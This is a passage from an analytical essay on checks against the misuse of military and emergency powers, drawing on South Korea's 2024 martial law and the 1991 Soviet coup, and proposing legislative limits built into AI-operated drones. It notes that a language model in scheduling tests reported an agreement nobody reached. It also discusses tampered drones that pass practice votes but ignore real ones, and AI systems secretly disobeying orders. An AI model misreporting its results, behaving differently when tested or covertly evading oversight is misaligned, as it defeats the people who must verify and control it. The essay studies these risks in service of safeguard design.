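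Under the American Constitution as interpreted in *Chadha*, a committee's refusal probably could not bind a president, so he would have to honour it voluntarily. A 2005 German law lets the government deploy forces without prior approval when danger is imminent, but the government must then promptly ask the Bundestag for approval and end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses. For minor deployments, the government has consent unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members ask for a debate within seven days. Such arrangements are easier in a parliamentary system than between an American president and a hostile Congress.

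### Consent that runs out

Expiry dates are the usual safeguard against open-ended authorizations of force. In 1983 Congress authorized American marines to stay in Lebanon for 18 months. It also decided when the War Powers Resolution's time limit had started to run, instead of leaving that to President Reagan. The marines left before the authorization expired, so the 18-month limit was never tested.

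The war with Iran shows that a deadline is weak when the president's lawyers decide whether the time is being counted. At the Brookings session, Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, suggested making the 60-day limit much shorter, defining "hostilities", strengthening the cutoff of funds and giving someone the right to sue. Courts have so far dismissed suits over the deadline without deciding whether a president broke the law. Service members sent to fight may have the best chance of getting a ruling, but a force of machines would put fewer people in that position.

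Days are also a poor measure of how much an automated force can do. At the pace of the first 24 hours in Iran, American forces would have struck 60,000 targets in 60 days. Congress could authorize a fixed number of strikes instead of a number of days. At that pace, a limit of 5,000 strikes would have required a new vote after five days, though a slow campaign would have taken several months to reach it. Every drone can record each weapon it releases, so the count would not depend on a letter from the president or on whether a ceasefire had ended the hostilities.

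A limit on strikes could run out in the middle of a battle, and an enemy might use it up faster by offering cheap decoys as targets. Interceptions should therefore not count towards the limit. Congress could also allow a short withdrawal period, like the 30 days in the War Powers Resolution, during which the force could attack only to protect retreating troops.

### Limits built into the machines

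Even a clear limit depends on the president's willingness to obey it. Kaine conceded in November that Congress could not make a president follow the law if he was determined to break it (Murray, *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*). Cutting off funds is a stronger check, but Senator Peter Welch warned that a president can move money within the Pentagon. A cutoff also works slowly against a force whose drones and ammunition Congress has already paid for.

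Software could enforce the limit. Each drone would need a valid legislative code for offensive missions, specifying the area, the number of strikes and an expiry date. If the code expired without renewal, the drone could still defend itself, intercept missiles and return to base, but it would not accept new offensive targets. Opponents of a war now need a two-thirds vote to stop it. Under this system, the president would need a majority vote to continue it.

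The limit's reliability would depend on the people who maintain it. If the president's engineers can change the code, he can order them to remove the limit. They could also leave it in place and classify an attack as defensive, much as Hegseth described the May mission in the strait as separate from the war. An enemy who learned the expiry date could attack just after it, when the force could still intercept missiles but not destroy their launchers.

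One compromise would let the president override the limit for a short time, but doing so would automatically and immediately notify the leaders of both parties and send them a record of every strike. This would make it harder for the president to claim that no hostilities were taking place, though it would not stop a president willing to defy Congress openly.

Congress would need to pass a law requiring such software, and a president is much more likely to sign it while he still needs Congress to pay for the drones.

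## Whether shared control survives an emergency

A president who had signed a law building Congress's limits into the drones could still try to escape them by declaring an emergency. *Emergency powers* let a government do things in a crisis that the law normally forbids, such as detaining people without charge, spending money the legislature never approved or using soldiers as police. Most shift authority from the legislature to the executive. How long the shift lasts depends on whether the emergency expires if the legislature does nothing, and on whether the legislature can end it against the executive's wishes.

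### Who has to act

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American president can declare an emergency alone, and the act does not define the term. The declaration lets the president use more than a hundred powers in other laws, including the power to call up as many as a million reservists. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal is routine. Every later president has renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

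The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers. After the Supreme Court's *Chadha* ruling in 1983, Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to build a border wall after Congress had refused most of the money. Both chambers voted to end it, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. The emergency lasted until he left office. The Insurrection Act also lets a president deploy troops at home against unrest without an emergency declaration, a time limit or a vote in Congress.

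Other countries require the legislature's approval early on, as the table shows.

| Law | Who declares | If the legislature does nothing | What the legislature can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, National Emergencies Act | President | Continues while the president renews it each year | End it with the president's signature or two thirds of each chamber |
| South Africa, 1996 constitution | President, under an act of parliament | Ends after 21 days | Extend it by majority once, then by 60% |
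| France, 1955 law | Cabinet | Ends after 12 days | Extend it by passing a law |
| South Korea, 1987 constitution (martial law) | President | Continues until the president lifts it | Require its end by a majority of all members |
| Germany, 1919 constitution | President | Continues until the president lifts it | Demand its end by majority, unless the president dissolves it first |

If the legislature deadlocks, a state of emergency continues in the United States but ends in South Africa. A government can avoid strict limits on emergencies, however, by using a different law. During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it every month without a vote. It lasted more than two years.

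### Seoul, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol had faced an opposition majority in South Korea's National Assembly since taking office in 2022. The Assembly introduced 22 impeachment motions against his officials and moved to cut his budget, and he vetoed many of its bills. At 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024 he announced martial law on television.

About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the Assembly, according to ICONnect, a constitutional law blog. Some members climbed over the walls to get in. Soon after 11:25 p.m., the new martial law commander, General Park An-su, issued a decree that banned political activity, including the Assembly's own. More than 200 soldiers arrived around midnight, and some broke windows to enter the main building. At 1:02 a.m., two hours and 35 minutes after Yoon's announcement, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end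 martial law. Soldiers began to leave soon afterwards, but Yoon and his cabinet did not formally lift martial law until 4:30 a.m.

The Assembly needed 151 of its 300 votes and did not need Yoon's signature. An American president can wait ten days before vetoing a resolution. The 190 members were only 63% of the Assembly, so they would have fallen short of the two thirds needed to override a veto if every absent member had come and voted against them.

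Another check had failed before the troops moved. The cabinet must deliberate before a president declares martial law. Yoon called 11 members to his office, but several later testified that he simply informed them of his decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He called nine others too late or not at all. Yoon could dismiss his ministers but not the Assembly, so the cabinet's failure counts against relying on officials the president appoints, as some proposals for certifying nuclear orders do.

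### How much the soldiers' reluctance mattered

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It credited the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. Testimony and later trials suggest that the soldiers' conduct was more mixed.

The clearest delay came when Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused to let military helicopters cross Seoul's airspace, which required his approval. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reports that he refused three times, starting at 10:46, because he got no clear answer about the purpose of the flight. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 11:40, about 40 minutes later than they otherwise would have. Kim only had to insist on an answer to a routine question, without deciding whether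 martial law was constitutional.

Colonel Cho Seong-hyun of the Capital Defense Command is a harder case. He testified that he objected to an order to remove lawmakers and told follow-up units to wait at Seogang Bridge instead of crossing to the Assembly. The defence ministry gave him a medal. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that prosecutors later found evidence he had first passed the order on, telling troops to leave their guns in the vehicles, take batons and go in. His order to wait came around 1 a.m., when the members were about to vote, so it probably did little to make the vote possible, though it may have prevented a clash in the hours that followed. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that one special prosecutor had treated his conduct as passive or as a refusal, but a second team indicted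 him in August 2026. His lawyers say he thought he was taking part in a counter-terrorism drill and held the troops back on purpose.

At least one explicit order to clear the chamber also came very late. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun testified that his superior, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, phoned him between 12:50 and 1:00 a.m. Lee said Kwak told him that the president wanted them to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out, cutting the electricity if necessary. Lee's brigade therefore had at most 12 minutes to act before the vote. Kwak said Yoon had given him the order on a secure phone, The Korea Times (2025) reported. Yoon denied this before the Constitutional Court, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025), but the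 court found that he had given the order.

Some officials obeyed one order and ignored another. According to Financial News (2025), the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, had his officers seal off the Assembly but testified that by 11:36 p.m. he had decided not to arrest lawmakers. A court still sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

Many of these witnesses faced prosecution, so they had good reason to describe themselves as reluctant. The judges who sentenced five senior commanders in September 2026 accepted part of this account, crediting General Park with forbidding tasers and blank rounds and another commander with sending his men in unarmed. But they attributed the absence of direct force mainly to field officers and soldiers who acted passively and to citizens who resisted, as 최 (2026) reported in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, a Korean article on the verdict.

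Refusals delayed the first troops by about 40 minutes, and soldiers' reluctance probably prevented bloodshed. The outcome also depended on members who climbed walls, people who barricaded the doors, and a plan that the trial court did not consider very sophisticated, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Nobody can know whether the vote would have failed if every soldier had been eager.

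### Where the courts drew the line

In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the court convicted him because he sent troops to stop the Assembly from working. The court did not treat unlawful martial law alone as insurrection, because that might deter a president from using the army in a genuine emergency. Yoon has appealed, and a higher court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

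The Constitutional Court also examined whether there had been an emergency. It held that martial law requires an actual crisis and that a president may not declare it as a "warning", as Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. The judges had months to consider this, while an officer or a machine would have had minutes. The district court's line is much easier to apply on the night, because anyone could see that soldiers were breaking into a parliament.

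Weimar Germany shows how a legislature can lose a similar power. Under Article 48 of the constitution, the president could rule by decree and use the army to restore order, but had to revoke his measures if the Reichstag, the lower house, demanded it. In July 1930 the Reichstag voted to revoke a budget decree. President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it the same day, as another article allowed, and soon reissued the decree. By 1932 he was issuing far more emergency decrees than the Reichstag was passing laws. In February 1933 Hitler's government used Article 48 to suspend basic rights, which stayed suspended until 1945. South Korean presidents have had no power to dissolve the Assembly since 1987, so Yoon could block a vote only by physically stopping its members.

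### Law and politics

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that legal checks do little to restrain the executive in a crisis. Only the executive has the information and speed to respond, so legislators grant most of what it asks for and judges hesitate to interfere. But Posner and Vermeule think politics still restrains presidents, who need public support and must persuade people that they are acting in good faith.

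Bruce Ackerman thinks better laws could help. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) he accepts that the executive must act first, but would let it act alone for only a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months. Further two-month extensions would need 60% of the vote, then 70%, then 80%. In a chamber of 100 members, any 21 could eventually end the emergency by voting against an extension. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency.

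France's experience supports Posner and Vermeule. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6, enough to meet even Ackerman's highest threshold. Parliament extended it five more times, and it lasted nearly two years. Ackerman's rule would have the most effect when support falls but stays above half. It could also let a small minority end emergency measures during a long war that most people supported.

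The evidence from Seoul supports both sides. Crowds gathered, and members of Yoon's own party joined the vote against him. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak 2025) lists this cross-party agreement among the causes of his defeat, along with the citizens, the hesitant troops and the opposition's speed. But because of the constitution, everyone knew in advance which vote would end martial law. When the Assembly held that vote, every soldier learned at once that the president was about to lose. The vote thus helped his opponents in the same way that a radio announcement helps the plotters in Naunihal Singh's account of coups.

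Evidence from many countries suggests but does not prove that the wording of emergency laws matters. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, even after they controlled for the disaster's severity. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

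Governments do not choose when earthquakes happen, so the comparison is fairer than one based on riots or wars. But countries with permissive emergency laws may also have weaker courts or worse hospitals. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) has a similar problem. It covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency, but the crisis behind the emergency may have caused some of that decline.

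### When the troops are machines

The political restraint that Posner and Vermeule rely on is weaker if nobody has to be persuaded to carry out the order. The helicopters reached the Assembly 73 minutes after Yoon's announcement. They would have taken about 33 minutes if Colonel Kim had not refused to clear their flights, and the members needed 155 minutes to gather and vote. Drones that cleared their own flights could have locked the building by 11 p.m. Drones that obeyed only one leader would not have hesitated in front of a crowd or left because of a vote.

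Engineers could reproduce some of the refusals. Software could reject any flight over the capital without a stated purpose, although a minister could type in a false one. A rule against entering the parliament or detaining its members would be stronger, because a machine could apply it using a location and a list of names, without having to determine whether the crisis is real. The drawback is that only people could rescue a parliament that terrorists had seized. Keeping machines out of domestic emergencies altogether, as Forethought tentatively suggests, would have a similar drawback on a larger scale but would preserve more of the human reluctance that helped in Seoul.

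The legislature's power to end an emergency could also be built into the force, if the machines could verify a vote without relying on the executive to report it. Each of 300 members could hold a digital key, and any emergency mission at home would end when 151 of them signed the same order. Members could sign from anywhere, so blocking the doors would not stop them. A thief would need 151 keys to forge a vote. In Seoul, the government would have had to keep 40 of the 190 members who voted from signing. Yoon's defence minister had ordered officers to locate the speaker and 14 party leaders for possible arrest. Even if all 15 had been among the 190 and had been caught, 175 members could still have signed.

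A signature does not show that the signer was free to refuse. This matters more for Ackerman's extensions, where soldiers could make members sign at gunpoint, than for ending a mission, since a president who wants to continue it would try to prevent signatures, not force them.

The machines also need an accurate list of members. If the president's officials maintain it, they can remove his opponents from it. An outgoing legislature could sign the list of its successors, but a defeated majority might refuse, so a court or election commission would need the power to sign it instead. That body would become a target too. On the night of martial law in South Korea, troops also entered the election commission, took duty officers' phones and photographed its computer system.

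A valid vote is useless if the executive can jam the signal that carries it. Emergency authority could therefore expire unless renewed, like the legislative codes for offensive missions, so that jamming would block the renewal and end the mission. The difficulty is choosing the time limit. In Seoul, a six-hour limit would have run out at 4:27 a.m., three minutes before Yoon gave in, and six hours is long enough for machines to arrest a legislature. A one-hour limit might end a genuine rescue halfway through. A short limit would be more practical if it applied only to missions against people inside the country.

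The hardest part of requiring several signatures, as with any limit built into the machines, is keeping the president's engineers from removing the requirement. The component that counts signatures should be small, separate from the AI and simple enough for outsiders to check completely. A language model should not do the counting, because one in the scheduling tests reported an agreement that nobody had reached. Any change to this component should need the legislature's signature as well as the president's.

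Inspectors could then test randomly chosen machines by sending them a practice vote. If somebody had tampered with a tenth of the force, which Tom Davidson thought could be enough for a coup, testing 29 machines would give a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁹). This works only if the machines cannot distinguish a practice vote from a real one. Otherwise, a tampered drone could stop in every test but fail to stop after a real vote.

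South Korea's appeals court held in April 2026 that officials do not have to follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. That principle would protect an engineer who refused to disable the vote counter. A president could look for another engineer but would still need someone to agree.

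## Control of Soviet nuclear forces during the August 1991 coup

Unlike the soldiers who hesitated in Seoul, who doubted only whether they should obey their president, the officers who ran the Soviet Union's nuclear forces in August 1991 had to work out who their president was. Eight senior officials, calling themselves the State Emergency Committee, had shut Mikhail Gorbachev in his holiday villa and announced that he was ill and that Vice President Gennady Yanaev had taken over. They wanted to stop the signing on 20 August of a treaty that would have moved power from Moscow to the republics. The eight included the defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. The coup collapsed on 21 August, but for three days outsiders could not tell who was able to launch about 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads.

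### What the three briefcases could do

Gorbachev, Yazov and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff (the military's central command body), each had a *Cheget*, a briefcase with a communications terminal inside. A Cheget let its user confer with the other two and send the General Staff permission to use nuclear weapons. It could not fire a missile, and the General Staff held the codes that unlocked the weapons. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* compares the permission to legal ownership and the codes to possession.

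Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the steps for answering an attack. In peacetime the launch equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported missiles, the duty officer at the General Staff's command post would connect the leaders in a conference call. If they agreed, they would send a *preliminary command* from their terminals, which connected the launch circuits without launching anything. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the launch order.

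According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited, the Soviet system accepted a launch order only after a "missile attack" signal. If the Soviet Union were striking first, there would be no such signal, so staff at the command post would have to create one by hand, on orders from both the president and the defence minister.

Accounts differ on whether one of the three men could authorize a launch alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991), Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet specialist in nuclear targeting, told American senators in September 1991 that all three had to agree, except when answering a nuclear attack. He said the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force also had to approve. Time reported in 1992 that any two terminals were enough. According to an account in The World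 (2016), one terminal was enough, although only the president could lawfully order a strike. Podvig thinks there is still no reliable information about who had to take part, but he is almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch by himself.

Part of this disagreement is about the difference between what the rules required and what the equipment allowed. Blair concluded in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* that the General Staff could start an attack without the politicians' permission because it had the codes. Everyone seems to agree that the General Staff could retaliate without the president in some circumstances. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists three conditions for this: equipment had to confirm the loss of contact with the president, sensors had to record nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the president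 had to have given permission beforehand.

### Three days in August

Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, the prosecutors who investigated the plotters, took testimony from the officers who looked after Gorbachev's terminal. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004) translates the main passages.

At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, the crew on duty at Foros, in Crimea, lost every line except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange, whose staff told them there had been a breakdown. Their terminal was in a guesthouse about 100 metres from Gorbachev's villa. The senior officer, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, went to see General Valentin Varennikov, who had come with a delegation to press Gorbachev to give up power. Varennikov told him that the lines were supposed to be dead and would stay dead for 24 hours, and that Gorbachev knew. Kirillov then asked the KGB general in charge of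 the bodyguards, who told him it was none of his business.

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division that enabled the president to command the nuclear forces. He heard about the communications failure soon after five o'clock, asked someone to look into it and went home. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. By then Boldyrev had heard on the radio that the Emergency Committee had taken power, and he understood that the rock slide was a cover story.

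At 6 a.m. on 19 August, Yazov told senior commanders that Yanaev was acting president and ordered the armed forces to a higher state of readiness. At 8:30 a general told Boldyrev to bring Gorbachev's terminal and its crew back to Moscow. Boldyrev could not telephone the crew's commander until a deputy head of the KGB allowed the call. The crew left the villa by 2 p.m. and flew to Moscow that evening in Gorbachev's plane, after erasing the terminal's memory. The officers obeyed the general in removing the terminal, although they were supposed to carry out only the president's orders.

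Yanaev probably never received a terminal of his own. Blair's research, which Tsypkin cites, found that the military was supposed to activate a spare Cheget for the vice president if the president died or lost office, but there is no evidence that it did so. Tsypkin plausibly infers that several top commanders were reluctant to hand it to a man who was drunk throughout the coup and might be in prison within a week, leaving them to answer to Gorbachev or to Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president leading the resistance.

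The other two terminals also seem to have stopped working. Tsypkin, citing a book by Valery Yarynich, reports that operators in Moscow switched them off after Gorbachev's terminal disappeared from the network. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes himself and made all three briefcases useless.

The best-known claim is that the commanders of the three services with strategic nuclear weapons decided among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. The commanders were Yuri Maksimov of the rocket forces, Vladimir Chernavin of the navy and Yevgeny Shaposhnikov of the air force. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, told senators this in September 1991, and Tsypkin repeats it, citing "well-informed sources".

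If his own testimony is right, Shaposhnikov opposed the coup by its second or third day. In the *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996), a translated transcript, he recalled that Yazov sent for him after a radio report that the air force supported Yeltsin. His colleagues advised him not to go, but he went, told Yazov that the army was doing something wrong, and left. He took the fact that he could leave as proof that Yazov was not fully committed. But Shaposhnikov had good reason to present his role favourably, since he had become defence minister as soon as the coup failed and, by the time he testified, commanded the armed forces of most of the former Soviet Union.

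Yazov pulled his troops out of Moscow on 21 August. Gorbachev returned early on the 22nd and got his nuclear terminal back, more than three days after losing it.

| Claim | What it rests on | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev's terminal lost contact at 4:32 p.m. on 18 August | Testimony to prosecutors from officers in Crimea and Moscow | Well documented |
| The plotters held working launch codes | Early press reports that they had seized the briefcase | Doubtful, since the crew erased its memory |
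| Yanaev never had a terminal | Blair's research and the lack of contrary evidence | Probable |
| Someone disabled the other two terminals | Yarynich's book and Moiseyev's interview | Probable, but they disagree about who did it and how |
| Three commanders agreed to disobey | Later statements, including Blair's to the Senate | Plausible, and hard to check |
| Moiseyev supported the coup | Tsypkin and some reports at the time | Disputed |
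| The General Staff could have launched without Gorbachev | Blair, Stepankov and others | Disputed, except for retaliation |

Moiseyev's loyalty matters a great deal because he controlled the General Staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) listed him among the coup's supporters, but the newspaper published a correction the next day. Gorbachev had just made Moiseyev defence minister and said Moiseyev had not supported the coup. Gorbachev replaced him with Shaposhnikov a day later.

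The officers' sworn accounts conflict on whether anyone could command the nuclear forces once the president's terminal was disconnected. Boldyrev testified that nobody could. Stepankov concluded from the same investigation that the generals of the army and the KGB had controlled the weapons all along. Senator Sam Nunn questioned Gorbachev in Moscow on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

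### What the division of authority achieved

Nobody has shown that the plotters tried or wanted to launch a missile, so the safeguards were never directly tested. The greater danger was probably a false alarm during those three days, when the officials on the conference call would have been a defence minister who was committing treason, a general whose loyalty was unclear, and possibly a drunken vice president.

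Because technical authority over the missiles was divided, several people could have stopped the plotters from launching them, whereas almost nobody had a formal veto over sending troops and tanks into Moscow. Yazov alone signed the directive that put the army on alert on 19 August. By Shaposhnikov's figures, about 5,000 troops and more than 350 tanks reinforced the Moscow garrison, and Yazov did not need anyone else's code to send them. On most accounts of the rules, a usable order to launch a first strike would have needed at least the president or an accepted successor, and then the cooperation of the General Staff.

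The terminals offered less protection than their number suggests. Yazov had one, and his subordinate Moiseyev had another. If any two were enough, as Time reported, the plotters needed only Moiseyev's agreement to authorize a launch. If the system required all three, Gorbachev's absence blocked them unless somebody activated the spare terminal for Yanaev. A rule that requires every principal's consent therefore offers little protection if plotters can easily replace a missing principal.

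Relying on the service commanders as a safeguard had a similar weakness. Blair thought a launch might still have been possible if the General Staff had given Yanaev a terminal and just one of the three commanders had cooperated. If each commander had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the plotters would have had a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of finding at least one who was willing. A pact to refuse would have lowered that chance by strengthening the resolve of anyone who wavered, but no law required the commanders to make one. Blair told the senators that the Soviet safeguards were stricter than America's, but that he found it "unsettling" for so much to depend on individual military chiefs.

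The reforms that followed dealt mostly with other problems. Shaposhnikov said that troop movements would now need the approval of the president and parliament, and that the papers would carry his signature and that of the chief of the General Staff. In August 1991 those signatures would have been Yazov's and Moiseyev's, so only the approval from outside the ministry would have been a check. Tsypkin knew of no changes to the nuclear command system. Yeltsin split up the KGB, and by 2004 the president's bodyguards, telephone lines and bunkers answered directly to the president. That makes it harder for a security service to cut off a president but does not restrain the president.

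### If the officers had been machines

The electronic locks and the preliminary command don't rely on anyone's conscience, so they would work just as well if AI systems replaced the officers, but they still depend on whoever administers them. If Moiseyev changed the codes on his own initiative, he may have kept them from the plotters, but a disloyal chief could have locked out Gorbachev in the same way.

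Engineers could also write a rule that switches off the remaining terminals when one disappears, but then anyone who can cut a cable could disarm the country, at least for a first strike. The Soviet system allowed retaliation without the president so that the country would not be left defenceless, but the KGB met one of the three conditions for this when it cut the lines at Foros. Such a launch remained barred only because there had been no nuclear explosions and, presumably, Gorbachev had not given prior permission. An automated force that treats a lost connection as a sign of enemy attack would need to allow for the possibility that someone in its own government cut it.

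The refusal to equip Yanaev is much less likely to have happened with AI systems in the generals' place. If Tsypkin is right, the generals held back for fear of punishment, and an AI system without that fear might have applied the succession rule. The transfer looked regular on paper. Yanaev's decree cited an article of the Soviet constitution that gave the vice president the president's powers if the president could not perform his duties, and the defence minister was treating him as the president.

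The commanders' pact is the hardest safeguard to reproduce. If three copies of one AI system ran the three services and shared a single judgement, with an 80% chance of refusing, they would all refuse 80% of the time and all comply 20% of the time. Three humans who decided independently, each with the same 80% chance of refusing, would all comply only 0.8% of the time. The copies would therefore be less likely than the humans to hand over any of the arsenal, but 25 times as likely to hand over all of it.

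Maksimov, Chernavin and Shaposhnikov reportedly agreed in secret to disobey the people who appeared to be in charge. The problem with building machines to do the same is that an AI system that can secretly disobey a usurper can also secretly disobey an elected president over policy. Designers could let such systems decline orders but not issue them, and make every refusal immediately visible to the legislature and the courts. That visibility would have exposed the commanders, but a machine needs the protection of secrecy less than a human officer does.

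Soviet engineers had already removed some of the opportunities for people to refuse a launch order. Blair described a system that let the General Staff fire land-based missiles remotely, bypassing the launch crews, so the two-person rule in missile silos would not have prevented a launch. The original plan for Perimeter, a backup system that sends launch orders by rocket, included a fully automatic mode in which a countdown would end in retaliation unless someone cancelled it. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that the engineers apparently never deployed that mode because nobody might have been able to stop it.

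### Telling the president from the usurper

Someone can have the code for a weapon without having the legal authority to use it. In November 1991 the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a draft for talks with the Soviets, asked whether the people with technical authority over the weapons were the same as those with political authority. It also proposed looking for indicators of whether the link from the legal authority to the weapon was intact. An AI-operated force would need such indicators at all times.

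At Foros, the terminal's equipment registered the break in communications at once. Within a day the officers had heard four explanations for Gorbachev's silence: a breakdown, a deliberate cut that he knew about, a rock slide and an illness. Colonel Vasil'ev, the crew's commander, rejected the illness story because Gorbachev was due to fly to Moscow that day and nobody had cancelled the flight. A system that compared the official story with the flight schedule, the guard roster and the telephone logs could have detected the same discrepancy faster. But the KGB ran the guards and the telephones, and plotters who knew what the system checked would have cancelled the flight.

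An AI-operated force would also have to determine whether the office had lawfully changed hands, which is a question of law as much as of fact. The American Constitution lets a vice president and a majority of the cabinet take power from a president they declare unable to serve. The president can take it back by writing to Congress, which decides the matter if the vice president and cabinet majority still disagree. Gorbachev could not have written to anyone during the coup. A force should therefore treat a president's silence as consent to his replacement only if he had a working way to object.

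A president in a coma cannot object either, so someone his rivals do not control has to see him in person. A legislature could send its own doctor and a member of each party, and the force could refuse to recognize a successor until they had reported. Even that might have failed in Moscow, because the chairman of the Soviet parliament, Anatoly Lukyanov, had taken part in the plotters' discussions, though he would not join their committee. The parliament was also not due to meet until 26 August.

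While command is disputed, a nuclear force can refuse to strike first and still respond to an actual attack. Neither claimant gains much from the delay, because occupying a capital doesn't require missiles. Waiting is riskier for the automated equivalent of Yazov's tanks. If they stop where they are when the dispute begins, a plotter can move them into the capital before cutting the president's telephone. They would instead have to return to barracks and recognize the order that sent them out as part of the dispute.
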